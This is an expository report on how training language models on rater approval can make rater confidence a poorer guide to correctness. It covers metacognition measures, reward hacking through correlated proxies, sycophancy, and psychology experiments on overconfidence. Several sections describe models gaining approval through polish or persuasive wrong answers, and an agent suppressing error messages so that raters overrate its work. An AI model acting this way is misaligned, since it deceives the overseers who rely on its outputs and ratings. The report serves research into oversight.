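# Rater confidence and accuracy when models are trained on rater approval

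## Confidence, accuracy and training on human approval

Developers of language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write, and then train the models to produce more of what the raters approve. People tend to be more confident in their judgements when they are right than when they are wrong, so overseers (whoever runs the training and decides which ratings to trust) can treat a rater's confidence as a rough guide to accuracy. Confidence could become a worse guide after training on approval, because a model can gain approval by making raters more confident without being correct more often.

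For example, a model is asked whether Lake Baikal or the five Great Lakes of North America together hold more water. It answers "Lake Baikal" and gives a few sentences of reasons. The rater finds this hard to believe and puts the chance that the answer is correct at 25%, which is the rater's output confidence. The rater therefore thinks the answer is 75% likely to be wrong, so the verdict is "wrong" and the rater's verdict confidence is 75%.

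Baikal does hold slightly more, so the output was correct and the rater's verdict, held with 75% confidence, was wrong. A confident error is a wrong verdict held with high confidence, and this one would clearly qualify at 95%. Approval is separate from the verdict, since the rater might doubt the answer and still mark it "good" for its clear prose, or believe it and mark it down for its tone.

To convert output confidence $p$ into verdict confidence, take the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Ratings of 10% and 90% therefore both give a verdict confidence of 90%. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a scale with the same structure, running from "sure A" to "sure B" with unsure answers in the middle. The conversion assumes that the rater changes verdict at 50%. If a rater passes an answer only above 80%, researchers would have to ask for the verdict separately.

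The distinction matters because findings about one kind of confidence do not necessarily apply to the other, and two bodies of research measure different kinds. Studies of AI outputs often measure output confidence. For example, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Psychologists who study metacognition, a person's ability to judge their own thinking, usually ask people to make a decision and then say how sure they are of it. This is verdict confidence, the only kind covered by the field's best-known measure, meta-d'.

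### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a rater tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. One way to measure it is the AUROC of output confidence (the name abbreviates "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Pick one correct and one incorrect output at random; the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence. With $N_+$ correct outputs, $N_-$ incorrect ones and confidence $C$,

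$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\left[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(C_i = C_j)\right]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print leaves out the half point for ties. The table below has many ties and needs it.)

Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches how often they are correct. If a calibrated rater gives each of a set of outputs a 60% chance of being correct, six in ten of them are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Ratings are grouped by confidence level, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each group, weighted by group size.

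The two properties can come apart completely. Here two invented raters give their output confidence on the same ten outputs, half of them correct.

| Output | In fact | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | correct | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | correct | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | correct | 40% | 95% |
| 5 | correct | 40% | 95% |
| 6 | incorrect | 60% | 85% |
| 7 | incorrect | 60% | 85% |
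| 8 | incorrect | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | incorrect | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | incorrect | 40% | 85% |

Rater A gave five outputs a 60% chance of being correct, and three of them are. A gave another five a 40% chance, and two of those are correct, so A's calibration error is zero. But of the 25 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect output, A rated the correct one higher in 9, the same in 12 and lower in 4. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

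Rater B ranks all 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1. But B is very poorly calibrated. None of the outputs to which B gives 85% confidence are correct, and the calibration error is 0.45. B accepts every output, so the false positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that a rater accepts as correct, is 100%.

An overseer should still prefer B. Anyone who has learned B's habits can read 95% as "correct" and 85% as "incorrect" and recover the truth every time, provided those habits stay the same on the next batch of outputs. Relabelling the scale wouldn't help much with A, whose numbers contain little information.

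Real raters can be much like A in how well they discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues who saw the models' ordinary explanations did so with AUROCs of 0.589 to 0.602, compared with 0.746 to 0.781 for the models' internal probabilities. Unlike A, the participants were also poorly calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly because they were overconfident in the model. Most had no expertise in the subjects, so the results apply more to lay raters than to specialists.

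When the table is converted into verdicts, Rater A accepts five outputs and rejects five. A is 60% confident in each verdict and is right on six of the ten. A's verdict confidence is again perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing which verdicts to keep because it is the same for every verdict.

### Judging one's own verdicts

A lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well verdict confidence separates a rater's right verdicts from their wrong ones. The AUROC formula also measures this if the $N_+$ cases are right verdicts and the $N_-$ cases are wrong ones. Psychologists call the result the type 2 AUROC. A scores 0.5 on it and B scores 1. Steyvers and colleagues note that their own AUROC parallels such measures. The arithmetic is the same, but a "correct case" in their data is a correct answer by the model, not a right verdict by the person, so this report calls their AUROC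 a measure of discrimination.

Sensitivity has an awkward dependence on discrimination. A rater who is guessing cannot know which guesses are the lucky ones, so someone with no discrimination can have no metacognitive sensitivity either. More generally, the better people are at a task, the more there is for their confidence to pick up. Meta-d' exists to deal with this, and it builds on a measure of discrimination called d':

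$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

For a rater of AI outputs, the hit rate is the share of correct outputs accepted as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs accepted as correct. The rater's ability to discriminate between the two, d', is $z$(hit rate) − $z$(false positive rate), where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A rater who accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones has a d' of about 1.4, as does a rater who accepts 90% of correct outputs and 47% of incorrect ones. The second rater is more lenient and accepts many more incorrect outputs, but discriminates about equally well. A rise in the false positive rate alone therefore does not show that discrimination has fallen.

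Meta-d' ignores how often the verdicts were right and works backwards from the confidence ratings. Imagine an ideal observer, who uses everything that went into the verdict when stating confidence. Meta-d' is the d' this observer would need in order to produce the pattern of confidence that the real rater produced:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \arg\max_{D}\; P(\text{observed confidence ratings} \mid \text{ideal observer with } d' = D)$$

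The fit gives the observer the same leniency as the real rater. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio meta-d'/d', and a value of 1 means that confidence draws on all the information behind the verdict. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulated a subject with a d' of 2 and added noise to the signal behind the confidence ratings while leaving the decisions unchanged. The d' stayed at 2.0, and efficiency dropped to about 0.64. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when people keep thinking after they decide.

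The correction makes a practical difference. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing sets of two-choice data. From the hardest to the easiest condition, meta-d' rose by about 2.5 standard deviations and the type 2 AUROC by about 2.3, while the ratio fell by less than 0.2. He found faults in every measure. He advises at least 100 judgements per person in studies that compare individuals, because with 50, scores from two halves of the same person's data agreed poorly. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, each participant judged 40 questions. Studies of that size have to pool data across raters, and the method in Fleming's paper does this.

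Which measure to use depends on what it is for. If a new model's outputs are harder to judge, discrimination falls and metacognitive sensitivity falls with it, but efficiency may not change. In that case, a psychologist would conclude that the raters' insight into their own judgement is intact. But an overseer who keeps every verdict given with more than 90% confidence still has a problem if a larger share of those verdicts is now wrong. Sensitivity and the number of confident errors are what matter to the overseer, and efficiency helps to explain why they changed.

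### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. Raters judge the model's outputs, typically by comparing two answers to one prompt and picking the better.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and to express its prediction as a score.
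3. The language model, in this role known as the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scores well.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the second step:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$; $r$ is the score, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The equation has no term for whether an answer is correct or how confident the rater is. A choice made with 51% confidence enters the data the same way as one made with 99% confidence.

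The score is thus a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the correctness that developers want here. Lambert calls the signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can over-optimize it. He also notes that RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward the ones that pass without using a rater, so the rater's confidence matters most for work that no program can check.

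RLHF usually runs in rounds, with raters judging new outputs from the updated policy each time. Raters whose choices trained the reward model in one round may therefore judge outputs shaped by those choices in the next. Such outputs are optimized items, meaning that they come from a policy trained to score well with raters or with a stand-in for them. Natural items are outputs or questions that nobody selected or trained for their effect on the rater. The distinction is blurry in practice. Nearly all commercial chat models have had some RLHF, so their answers count as natural only in relation to a further round of training. Picking the highest-scoring of a hundred answers also optimizes for the rater's approval, even though the policy stays the same.

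### What confidence on natural items can tell an overseer

Even if an overseer has carefully measured raters on natural items and found good metacognitive sensitivity, that result may not hold for optimized items. Fleming and Lau describe metacognitive sensitivity as "a property of the individual, or at least a particular condition in the experiment". If sensitivity belongs to the rater alone, it should carry over to new outputs, but if it also depends on the kind of item, the old measurement may no longer apply once training changes the outputs. The methods above assume roughly constant difficulty, so that fluctuations in confidence come from noise inside the observer, but RLHF changes the items themselves, toward ones that raters approve of.

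Training a model on human approval could separate raters' confidence from their accuracy in several ways. The best-known experiment on a trained model, by Wen and colleagues, is still disputed. The question matters in practice because training pipelines already use confidence, or something like it, to decide which labels count.

Rater confidence can be used to weight ratings when training the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving ratings less weight where raters contradict themselves or one another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) bases its weights on agreement among raters, adjusted for each rater's reliability, and has a setting that strongly favours "high-confidence samples", meaning those with high consensus. If every rater makes the same error, consensus is perfect and the mistaken rating gets the highest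 possible weight. The method also leaves out tie votes when it computes agreement, on the grounds that they usually express uncertainty or indifference, so a comparison with eight undecided raters and two who agree would look fully consistent.

Keeping only the most confident labels is a blunter version of the same idea, and it can work well. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) had a small language model label comparisons from a public preference dataset, then trained a larger model on only the labels with the highest confidence. With the top 30%, the larger of the paper's two trained models scored 71.3 on its accuracy measure, against 63.2 with all the small model's labels and 61.8 with human labels. This result concerns a model's confidence on a fixed set of comparisons, so the outputs being compared could not adapt to the labeller.

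Confidence can also determine which items people review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI rater that checks factual sentences from Google's Gemini models, and measured its confidence as the share of repeated runs that agreed. People reviewed the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, for which 62% or fewer of the runs agreed. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues credit the gain partly to fairly good calibration and partly to people and the AI rater tending to fail on different sentences.

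All four schemes use agreement, consistency or a model's own certainty in place of a person's stated confidence. Like stated confidence, these measures can be high when a judgment is wrong. In the fact-checking case, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes. About 111 were in sentences that went to people, and the other 125 or so were above the 62% confidence threshold, where the AI rater's decision was final. Any error produced by optimization that raised the AI rater's confidence above that threshold would also escape human review.

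## Theory: how optimization can separate confidence from correctness

Suppose a rater reads a worked answer to a physics problem, redoes one line of the algebra, and puts the chance that the answer is correct at 80%. Some of that confidence comes from finding that line correct, and the rest from things the rater noticed without checking, such as fluent prose, tidy formatting and an assured tone. On natural items these signs are some evidence of correctness, since a model that is accurate on a topic usually also writes well about it. Psychologists have long treated confidence as partly an inference from such cues.

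A simple cue model puts this in symbols. Let $x$ be the rater's confidence in an output, on a scale with no upper or lower limit, $e$ the evidence the rater has checked, and $s$ the surface cues:

$$x = a\,e + b\,s + \text{noise}$$

It makes sense for a rater with little time to give $s$ a large weight, as long as $s$ correlates with correctness. But the policy can raise $x$ by raising either $e$ or $s$. It generally has to be correct, or wrong in a way that the rater's check misses, to raise $e$, whereas it can raise $s$ just by writing differently. If training raises only $s$, confidence increases without any gain in accuracy.

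### A worked example

Say that half of a model's outputs are correct, and that $x$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for correct outputs and on 0 for incorrect ones. A calibrated rater then reports an output confidence of $\sigma(x-0.5)$, so $x = 0.5$ means 50% and $x = 2.7$ means 90%. The rater accepts anything above 0.5. For two normal curves like these, the AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. With a gap of 1 it is 0.76. (This rater is good. The AUROCs of about 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found in lay participants correspond to a gap of about a third.)

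Now suppose checked evidence accounts for 0.2 of the gap and surface cues for the other 0.8. The table shows three changes training could make while accuracy stays at 50% and the rater's habits stay fixed.

| Change in $x$ | AUROC of output confidence | Incorrect outputs accepted | Verdicts that are right | Type 2 AUROC | Wrong verdicts among those above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
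| None | 0.76 | 31% | 69% | 0.66 | 7% |
| Incorrect outputs +0.8 | 0.56 | 62% | 54% | 0.53 | 39% |
| Incorrect outputs +1.5 | 0.36 | 84% | 43% | 0.43 | 72% |
| All outputs +1 | 0.76 | 69% | 62% | 0.64 | 15% |

If the policy learns to write its incorrect outputs as well as its correct ones, the rise is 0.8. Only the checked evidence then separates the two groups, because surface cues no longer differ between them. Incorrect outputs could easily gain more than correct ones, because the correct ones were already well written and had less room to improve.

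With a rise of 1.5, the incorrect outputs are more polished than the correct ones, which could happen if the policy made up for weak content with extra reassurance. The AUROC is now below chance, meaning the rater will usually trust an incorrect output more than a correct one.

If every output's score rises by 1, the outputs stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the rater now accepts 69% of incorrect outputs, up from 31%, and the share of errors among the most confident verdicts doubles.

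### Three different failures

A uniform rise in confidence damages calibration, but it is the easiest failure to repair because an overseer who knows the size of the shift can subtract it. It barely changes the type 2 AUROC, which, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains, is unaffected by a general preference for high or low confidence ratings. The AUROC in the table still drops slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, because output confidence determines the verdict, so raising it also turns some rejections into acceptances.

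Lower discrimination is worse, because no rescaling can recover the lost information. It also reduces metacognitive sensitivity, even in a rater with perfect insight into their own judgement. The verdict and the confidence depend on the same weakened signal, so high confidence no longer distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. In this example, verdict confidence is the distance of $x$ from the threshold. Before training, an output at $x = 2.5$ is 7.4 times as likely to be correct as incorrect, so the rater's 88% confidence is justified. Once training has raised $x$ by 0.8 for incorrect outputs, the odds at the same point are only 1.4 to 1, and a rater who still reports 88% confidence is right 58% of the time.

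Fleming and Lau give the general rule that, under the standard assumption of normal distributions, discrimination and leniency together completely determine how well an ideal observer's confidence can separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Metacognitive efficiency is 1 in every row of the table because the rater uses the same $x$ for the verdict and the confidence.

Efficiency falls when a cue affects the stated confidence without affecting the verdict. For example, a rater might decide by checking the algebra but base their confidence partly on how smoothly the answer read. The verdicts are as good as before, but polish adds noise to the confidence, much like the noise Fleming added in his simulation. Researchers can detect this only if they ask for the verdict and the confidence separately. If raters give only a single probability, a misleading cue shifts both together, and the effect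 looks mostly like a loss of discrimination.

### What optimization favours

The cue model assumes that training would raise surface cues. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition under which it does. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the condition holds for any property of an output.

They start from the usual training objective: maximize the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before training, called the base policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. With perfect optimization, the trained policy's probability of giving output $y$ to prompt $q$ is

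$$\pi_\beta(y \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid q)\, e^{\beta r(q,y)}}{Z_q}$$

where $r$ is the score, $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, and $Z_q$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each output's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. For any property $g$, the average after training minus the average before is

$$\frac{1}{Z_q}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)$$

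A property becomes more common if it is correlated with high weights among the base policy's outputs, whether or not it is related to correctness.

Both correctness and polish can satisfy this condition, and they usually will if raters reward both. How much each one changes depends on how often the base policy already produces it. For a yes-or-no property with starting frequency $p$, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and vanishes near 0% and 100%. For example, a base policy might answer a hard question correctly 2% of the time and in polished prose 50% of the time, independently. If correctness and polish each add one point to the score, then at $\beta = 2$ correct answers go from 2% to 13% and polished ones from 50% to 88%, so most of the outputs are now polished and wrong.

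Selection can weaken the relation between confidence and correctness even if the policy never writes a new kind of answer and raters judge every answer exactly as before. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The base policy gives a convincing answer to 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Convincing answers are correct 95% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, and unconvincing answers are correct 10% of the time on both. Before selection, 88.5% of convincing answers are correct, largely because most of them answer easy questions.

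If the policy is then trained until it always finds a convincing answer, half of its convincing answers will be to hard questions, and only 62.5% of all its convincing answers will be correct. Its overall accuracy rises from 49% to 62.5%, but the rater's confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness. A rater who could tell hard questions from easy ones could correct for this, because within each group a convincing answer is as likely to be correct as before.

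### Correlated proxies

An overseer who finds that confidence tracks correctness on natural items has measured a correlation under one policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this point. In their terms, $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

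$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\tilde R]}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[R]}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

(In this formula and the bound below, $r$ is a correlation rather than a score.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a simulated motorway with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them never get on.

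The definition doesn't constrain the proxy on outputs that the base policy never or almost never produces, so the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong there. Even a very high correlation therefore gives little protection. Suppose half of the base policy's outputs are correct and score 1. Of the incorrect ones, 99% score 0, and 1% are extremely persuasive and score 3. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.92, and the AUROC is 0.99.

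Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, mild optimization ($\beta = 1$) raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. Stronger optimization ($\beta = 3$) lowers it to 20%, because the exponential weights on the persuasive errors are now so large that these errors make up most of the outputs. The AUROC falls to 0.01. An overseer could in principle have predicted this, but only one in 200 outputs from the base policy is a persuasive error, so a random check of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which rare but very high-scoring outputs reverse the direction of the change.

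When this definition is applied to raters, the proxy is output confidence, and the true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. In the first worked example, the correlation between the two starts at 0.45. It drops to 0.10 when confidence in the incorrect outputs rises by 0.8, and to −0.24 when it rises by 1.5. Accuracy stays at 50% throughout, so neither case counts as reward hacking, which the definition limits to cases where true reward falls below the base policy's level. A developer who checked only for reward hacking could therefore miss that raters had become more confident in incorrect outputs than in correct ones.

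Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings, including RLHF. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy without restraint. In the RLHF test, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. However, the "true reward" there was a large reward model's score and the proxy was a smaller model's, so the result shows only that one model's scores can stop tracking another's. No person rated the outputs for correctness or reported their confidence.

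### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the cue model, the rater could check more but doesn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who cannot check because they never see everything the AI did. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log file. If an installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message. The rater then sees a log with no mention of the package and has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

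If a failed installation is worth −1 and a skipped one 0, a rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure will value that log at −0.2, compared with −1 for a visible error. Hiding the error therefore gets the agent a higher rating, even though the rater knows that agents sometimes do it. In the version that Lang and colleagues analyse, hiding is itself penalised, so open logging can be the better choice if the rater is suspicious enough. They trained a simple agent on simulated choices, and it switched from hiding to open logging at exactly the point they had calculated.

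In the general model, the agent produces a sequence of events $\vec s$ with true value $G(\vec s)$, and the rater sees $O(\vec s)$. The rater has beliefs $B$ about which events could lie behind an observation and judges by the expected value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,')$$

Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything when choosing. It therefore learns apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of true value, $G$, and trains the policy to maximize average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of average true value, $J$.

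Lang and colleagues split the difference into two errors. Overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and is zero if it does not. Underestimation error is the reverse. They then compare the policy that RLHF would produce with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that average overestimation error is higher and the policy looks better to the rater. The hidden error message is a case of this. The definition concerns only the rater's mistakes and the apparent value, so a policy can meet it without intending to deceive anyone.
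- Overjustification means that average underestimation error is lower, but at the expense of true value. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read.

They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly optimal, and RLHF favours no truly optimal policy, then average overestimation error must be higher than under the truly best policy, average underestimation error must be lower, or both. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals average overestimation error minus average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference grows, which requires at least one of those changes.

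For answers that are simply correct or incorrect, let $G$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The apparent value of an answer is then the rater's output confidence, $J_{\text{obs}}$ is average confidence, and $J$ is accuracy. The theorem becomes a result about calibration. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by more than it would under the best policy. The theorem doesn't imply that discrimination falls, and overjustification could even improve it by making raters surer of correct answers. The theorem's comparison is with the best possible policy, not with the policy before training.

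The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows which problems knowledge can solve. In the worked example, a rater who knew that every output had risen by 1 would subtract 1 and judge as well as before. If the incorrect outputs had risen by 1.5, the rater would start distrusting polish, and the AUROC would go from 0.36 to 0.64. If the incorrect outputs had risen by 0.8, the rater would learn to report close to 50% for nearly every output. This would eliminate both confident errors and confident correct verdicts, and the AUROC would still be 0.56.

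### When the relation should survive

Under the same models, confidence will often remain a good guide to correctness. Suppose checking is easy, so that 0.8 of the original gap comes from checked evidence and only 0.2 from surface cues. If training then gives incorrect outputs the same polish as correct ones, the AUROC falls only from 0.76 to 0.71. A rater who can run the code or look up the fact in a few seconds has little reason to rely on how the answer reads. Partial checks are less reliable because a policy can learn to be correct only where raters tend to look.

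Rater confidence should also remain a good sign of correctness where correctness is the easiest route to approval, meaning that the base policy often produces correct answers and raters score them higher. For some evidence on this, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests something false. Half the answers agreed with the user and half corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on those where corrections scored higher. These scores come from reward models, though, and don't show how confident a rater would be in either answer.

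The policy can also stay close to its starting point, where the overseer measured the relation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true reward changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in average reward from the base policy to the new one, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the two policies. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. If the proxy improves by more than the square-root term, true reward cannot have fallen.

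With the worked example's correlation of 0.45, training that raises average confidence by one standard deviation is certain not to lower accuracy as long as $\chi^2$ is at most 1.25. Raising any average by one standard deviation requires a $\chi^2$ of at least 1, so the guarantee covers only policies that raise confidence with close to the smallest possible $\chi^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about 5.3.

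The bound covers average correctness, not the relation between confidence and correctness. Staying close to the base policy also limits changes in other averages, but it does much less to limit rare events. In the worked example, incorrect outputs that the rater accepts with more than 90% confidence make up about 0.2% of all outputs. That share could rise to 1.5% even with a very small divergence from the base policy ($\chi^2 = 0.1$). An overseer who relies on the rater's most confident verdicts would be exposed to this increase.

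Some restraint helps in practice. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test, the usual KL penalty brought the true reward to 16.81, slightly above the base policy's 16.37, and a $\chi^2$ penalty, the basis for one family of protective training methods, brought it to 16.94. Each penalty was set to its best strength, which a developer who couldn't see the true reward would have to guess. The starting model also has to be good enough to be worth staying close to, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) say of the KL penalty in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

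### What the theorems assume about people

Lang and colleagues assume that a rater computes each option's expected value over everything that might have happened, then picks the better option with a probability that depends on the difference between the values. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and they consider it optimistic because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. In a complex setting nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight (2025)* models the rater as having beliefs about a limited set of features.

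Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. This supports the part of the model in which ratings depend on what raters think lies behind an output. It also means that beliefs can change during training, whereas Lang and colleagues hold them fixed. Raters who learn that models produce polish easily might discount it, which would protect the relation between confidence and accuracy. Raters who have had good experiences with a model might check its outputs less, which would damage that relation.

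Another shared assumption, that raters have stable preferences, looks doubtful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the whole scale. Such noise doesn't necessarily favour incorrect outputs, but it weakens the connection between ratings and what raters believe about correctness. Wu separately corrupted half of the preference data and used the resulting reward model to pick the best of several outputs. The picks were no better than random, but the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

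None of the theorems includes verdict confidence, so they don't predict metacognitive efficiency. The cue model does predict how discrimination and sensitivity change, but the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example are invented. For real raters, these changes depend on how much of their discrimination on natural items comes from surface cues, and on how quickly they stop trusting those cues once incorrect outputs have them too.

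## Psychology experiments with ordinary and misleading items

Psychologists have weakened and even reversed the relation between confidence and accuracy just by changing the questions. In the usual experiment, a person picks one of two answers and then says how likely it is to be correct, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). The experiments therefore measure verdict confidence and the person's own accuracy. No AI is involved, but the participants, like raters, have to decide which answers to believe.

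### Random questions and selected questions

Most people asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants don't know the figures. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people then look for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. When only one of two large West German cities had a team, that city was the larger in 91% of cases. Someone who has picked up this regularity will choose the city with the team and be about 90% confident.

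That confidence is well calibrated if the pairs come at random from all large cities, because the cue is right about as often as the person expects. It is too high if someone has picked questions on which the usual cues mislead. For example, almost everyone gets it wrong when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north. (Rome is.)

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students two sets of questions. For one set they used representative sampling, which means drawing items at random from a defined population. They drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 pairs. The other set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

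| | Random city pairs | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Answers correct | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| Answers correct when 100% confident | 90.8% | 72.4% |

An overseer who kept only the answers given with full confidence would have had 9% errors in the first set and 28% in the second. Confidence still carried some information on the selected questions, where accuracy rose from 58% at 81–90% confidence to 72% at full confidence. These questions mainly worsened calibration. In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence was 2.8 percentage points on random city pairs and 15.4 on the selected questions.

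The students had a better idea of their overall accuracy than their confidence suggests. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On the selected questions, these estimates were on average about one answer too low, whereas their confidence in individual answers implied about seven too many. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students estimated that some of their "100% certain" answers were wrong. Most explained afterwards that they had been certain each time, but knew some answers would be wrong and couldn't say which.

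Raters who can estimate their own error rate could therefore help an overseer correct for overconfidence, but not find the errors. Even that estimate may be wrong for a new batch. Gigerenzer and colleagues think the students relied on their experience of earlier tests, which tend to include tricky questions. On the random city pairs, this habit made them underestimate their score by about nine out of 50. Warning students about overconfidence made no difference, and a prize for the best performance slightly raised their confidence without raising their accuracy.

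### Does item selection explain all overconfidence?

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city pairs were easier than the general-knowledge questions. The students got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge ones, and people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Griffin and Tversky's own questions, about the population, voting rates and education levels of American states, produced overconfidence on topics where accuracy was between 49% and 68%. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge set in difficulty, and found the same overconfidence. They took this to mean that overconfidence depended on how the questions were selected rather than on their subject, but the result fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation equally well.

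Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, replied with a review of studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. It covered 95 groups of participants who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered representative ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, but accuracy was 72% on representative questions and 64% on selected ones. Juslin's own experiments in 1994 were among the first to find almost no overconfidence with representative questions.

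Juslin and colleagues then compared selected and representative question sets of equal difficulty, on which people were right about 65% of the time. People were overconfident by 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones. Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is the same, but it accounts for only about half of the overconfidence on hard questions.

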